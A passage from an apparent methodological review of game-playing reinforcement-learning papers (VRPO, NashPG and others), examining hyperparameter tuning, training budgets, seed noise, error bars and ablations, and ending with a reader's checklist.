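VRPO's main comparison has the same weakness, and its appendix makes it possible to measure the effect. This table shows VRPO's exploitability at each starting strength, followed by that of the best rival at the same strength:

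| Starting strength | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.232 against 0.134 | 0.325 against 0.142 | 0.330 against 0.143 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 against 0.095 | 0.140 against 0.103 | 0.127 against 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 against 0.115 | 0.089 against 0.121 | 0.099 against 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 against 0.203 | 0.107 against 0.162 | 0.129 against 0.179 |

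VRPO wins every game at 0.1 and 0.2, and loses every game at 0.02 and 0.05. The main comparison uses 0.1, which is VRPO's best value in all three games. The rivals did best at 0.05 in eleven of the twelve combinations of rival and game. When each algorithm uses its own best value, VRPO's lead over the strongest rival shrinks to about 9%, 14% and 3% in the three games.

One possible explanation is that a regularisation strength of 0.1 may have less effect in VRPO than in PPO. Many PPO programs divide their estimates of how good each move is by the standard deviation within each batch. VRPO's estimates vary less, so they would be divided by a smaller number and count for more against the regularisation penalty. The code would show whether the programs compared here do this.

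The other two shared sweeps varied the clipping coefficient and λ, which sets how far ahead the algorithm looks, but kept the regularisation strength at 0.1. So nobody tested, for example, PPG with both a strength of 0.05 and a looser clipping rule, although each change helped it on its own in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. A joint search might improve the rivals further, and VRPO as well.

Fan and Farina deserve credit for running these three sweeps on all five algorithms and printing every result, including those that weaken their headline claim. The results still suggest that VRPO is an improvement, especially in the two board games, but they do not support a lead of more than 15% over rivals that each use their own best regularisation strength.

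### How long the algorithms trained

Fan and Farina note that their baselines did better than the results in the 7,000-run study. This could suggest that they tuned the baselines better, but the runs were also longer. They trained each algorithm for 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games:

$$2{,}000\times2{,}048=4{,}096{,}000\text{ games}.$$

Each of the two board games lasts at least five moves, so this comes to at least 20.5 million steps, whereas Rudolph and colleagues stopped at ten million. A game can last up to 18 moves under the abrupt rules, so the total could be several times theirs. In Liar's Dice, where a game can end after one bid and one call, the minimum is only about 8 million.

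The two studies also used different networks and optimisers. Both define exploitability in the same way, but a reader can't attribute the difference between VRPO's exploitability of 0.09 and a figure for PPO from the 7,000-run study to the algorithm. These differences between the studies don't affect the comparison within Fan and Farina's paper, where every algorithm trained on the same number of games. VRPO took only 4% to 7% longer per iteration than MAPPO in these three games, so giving them equal computing time would hardly change the result.

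In the NashPG paper, MMD made 250,000 updates in every game except Kuhn poker, each based on 64 steps from each of 64 parallel games. That is about 1.02 billion steps, or a hundred times the budget in the 7,000-run study. NashPG, R-NaD, NFSP and PSRO each had 25 rounds of 10,000 updates, which is also 250,000 updates.

The extra games PSRO plays to measure its strategies against each other make little difference here. Yu and colleagues describe using 128,000 steps for each pairing, so measuring all 625 ordered pairs of 25 strategies would add only 80 million steps, or 8% of the training budget.

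Such a long budget helps show where each algorithm ends up. But it makes the choice of MMD's regularisation strength more important, because more training reduces the errors from incomplete learning but not the bias from a fixed reference.

Farina and Sandholm plot whole learning curves, which show a case where the stopping point matters. They tested two ways of mixing exploration into their algorithm. One was sometimes ahead very early in training, but the other did better overall, and they used that one in the main comparison.

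### What five seeds can show

Five runs per algorithm are enough to establish only large gaps, such as the factor of two to four in Farina and Sandholm's paper. VRPO's smaller leads are less certain.

Fan and Farina's appendix happens to contain a useful check on the noise. VRPO's standard configuration appears in all three shared sweeps, with slightly different results each time:

| Game | Regularisation sweep | Clipping sweep | λ sweep | Average |
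|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.094 |

VRPO's leads of 9%, 14% and 3% over the best rival came from the regularisation sweep, where its results were the worst of the three in Abrupt Dark Hex and Liar's Dice. With the averages, these leads become about 14%, 14% and 8%. The rivals' figures may also be too good, since each is the best of 16 noisy results (four rivals at four strengths). Training the best configuration of each algorithm on new seeds, as in the 7,000-run study, would settle the matter.

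A reader can sometimes find a problem from the size of the error bars alone. Yu and colleagues had NashPG play 1,024 games against each rival for each of five training seeds. A win in Battleship is worth 1 and a loss −1, so luck in the matches alone should give the average of 1,024 games a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{1{,}024}$, or 0.03. Differences between training runs should only add to this. But the paper reports standard deviations of 0.008 or less for three of the four rivals in Battleship. Perhaps the averages include more games than the paper mentions, or the program scales the payoffs differently. A reader should check the code before relying on these error bars.

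This matters most for the comparison with MMD, which was NashPG's closest rival in two of the three large games. NashPG led by 0.008 ± 0.035 in Liar's Dice and 0.004 ± 0.007 in Battleship, and Yu and colleagues rightly treat both margins as unreliable. In no-limit poker, NashPG led MMD more clearly, by 0.111 ± 0.023 of a stack.

### Which strategy the researchers measured

An algorithm can produce several strategies, and a paper may use a different one for each test. When Fan and Farina measured exploitability, VRPO chose moves according to its learned probabilities. In matches of Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, it always chose its most probable move. In poker, they sharpened the probabilities so that likely moves became even more likely. They explain that regularisation keeps some bad moves in the strategy, which this adjustment removes.

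VRPO's Dou Dizhu program plays without randomness, which is a sensible way to win matches. It beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per game over 100,000 duplicate deals. But a strategy without randomness can be easy to exploit, so VRPO's low exploitability in the smaller games is weak evidence of how its Dou Dizhu program would do against an opponent who had studied it.

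The larger games in the NashPG paper are too big for exact exploitability calculations, so Yu and colleagues trained opponents against the finished strategies. Each opponent had 10,000 updates, only 4% as many as the strategy it faced. The team warns that the results are lower bounds on exploitability and adds matches as a second test. The two rankings broadly agree, which is reassuring, though both tests could miss the same weakness.

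### Which part of the algorithm won

NashPG and R-NaD both keep replacing their reference strategy. Between replacements, NashPG updates its current strategy with PPO, while R-NaD uses neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD). When NashPG beats R-NaD, either the way it handles the reference or its update rule could be responsible.

Yu and colleagues tested this by putting PPO inside R-NaD and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In the smallest games, including Kuhn and Leduc, the change sometimes made R-NaD worse. In larger games it helped a lot, and in some of them R-NaD with PPO did about as well as NashPG. They conclude that most of NashPG's advantage over R-NaD in these games came from PPO.

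This is the most useful experiment in the paper, even though it takes some credit away from NashPG. A table that listed only NashPG and R-NaD would have suggested that NashPG had a better way of finding equilibria. The experiment also gives a possible reason for R-NaD's weaker results in the 7,000-run study, which used the original update rule.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the update rule from the effect of its settings. The shared learning rate of 0.0003 is a common choice for PPO, and the only sweep the paper describes for R-NaD was over regularisation strength. NeuRD might do better with a different learning rate. A small sweep of the learning rate for both versions of R-NaD would show whether PPO is the better rule or was just easier to set up.

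The other comparisons have similar complications:

- **The NFSP in the NashPG paper is not Heinrich and Silver's algorithm.** It trains a new PPO network from scratch in each of 25 rounds, against an even mixture of all the earlier networks. The original keeps training the same two networks throughout. A poor result for one version doesn't tell us much about the other.
- **VRPO makes two changes to PPO.** Besides judging moves differently, it trains its prediction network on games from the last 64 iterations, whereas PPO normally uses only the latest batch. Fan and Farina also tested VRPO without the older games, and found that a larger memory did no harm. Readers who want to credit the new way of judging moves should compare that version with PPO.
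- **Farina and Sandholm compared tables with neural networks.** Their own algorithm and online MCCFR are tabular, while NFSP and the policy gradient methods use networks, so part of the gap may come from the storage method. The result doesn't show which algorithm would win in a game too large for a table.

### A checklist for readers

The last column shows whether the paper alone is usually enough or a reader also needs the code. "Logs" means the researchers' records of every run, which few teams publish.

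| Check | What to look for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Does it name the games, the measure and the length of training? | Paper |
| Rivals | Does each one match the original algorithm, or only share its name? | Paper, then code |
| Tuning effort | How many configurations did each algorithm get, and did anyone consult the rivals' designers? | Paper |
| Search range | Do the best values lie at the end of the range? | Paper, if it prints the best configurations |
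| Shared settings | Is the shared value good for every algorithm, or mainly for the new one? | Paper, if it prints the sweeps |
| Meaning of a setting | Does the same number have the same effect in each program? | Code |
| Consistency | Do the main text and the appendix give the same values? | Paper; the code shows which is right |
| Run length | Multiply updates by games or steps per update. Do all the algorithms get the same total? | Paper |
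| Definition of a step | Do both players' moves and extra measuring games count? | Code |
| Seeds | Did the final runs use new seeds? | Paper; logs to confirm |
| Error bars | Do they show a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval? Are they smaller than luck would allow? | Paper |
| Measure | Does the formula halve the sum, and is the exploitability exact? | Paper |
| Strategy tested | Is it the trained strategy, an average, or a version with less randomness? | Paper, then code |
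| Source of the gain | Did anyone put the new component into an old algorithm, or remove it from the new one? | Paper |
| Missing results | Did the team leave out any games, runs or failed sweeps? | Logs |
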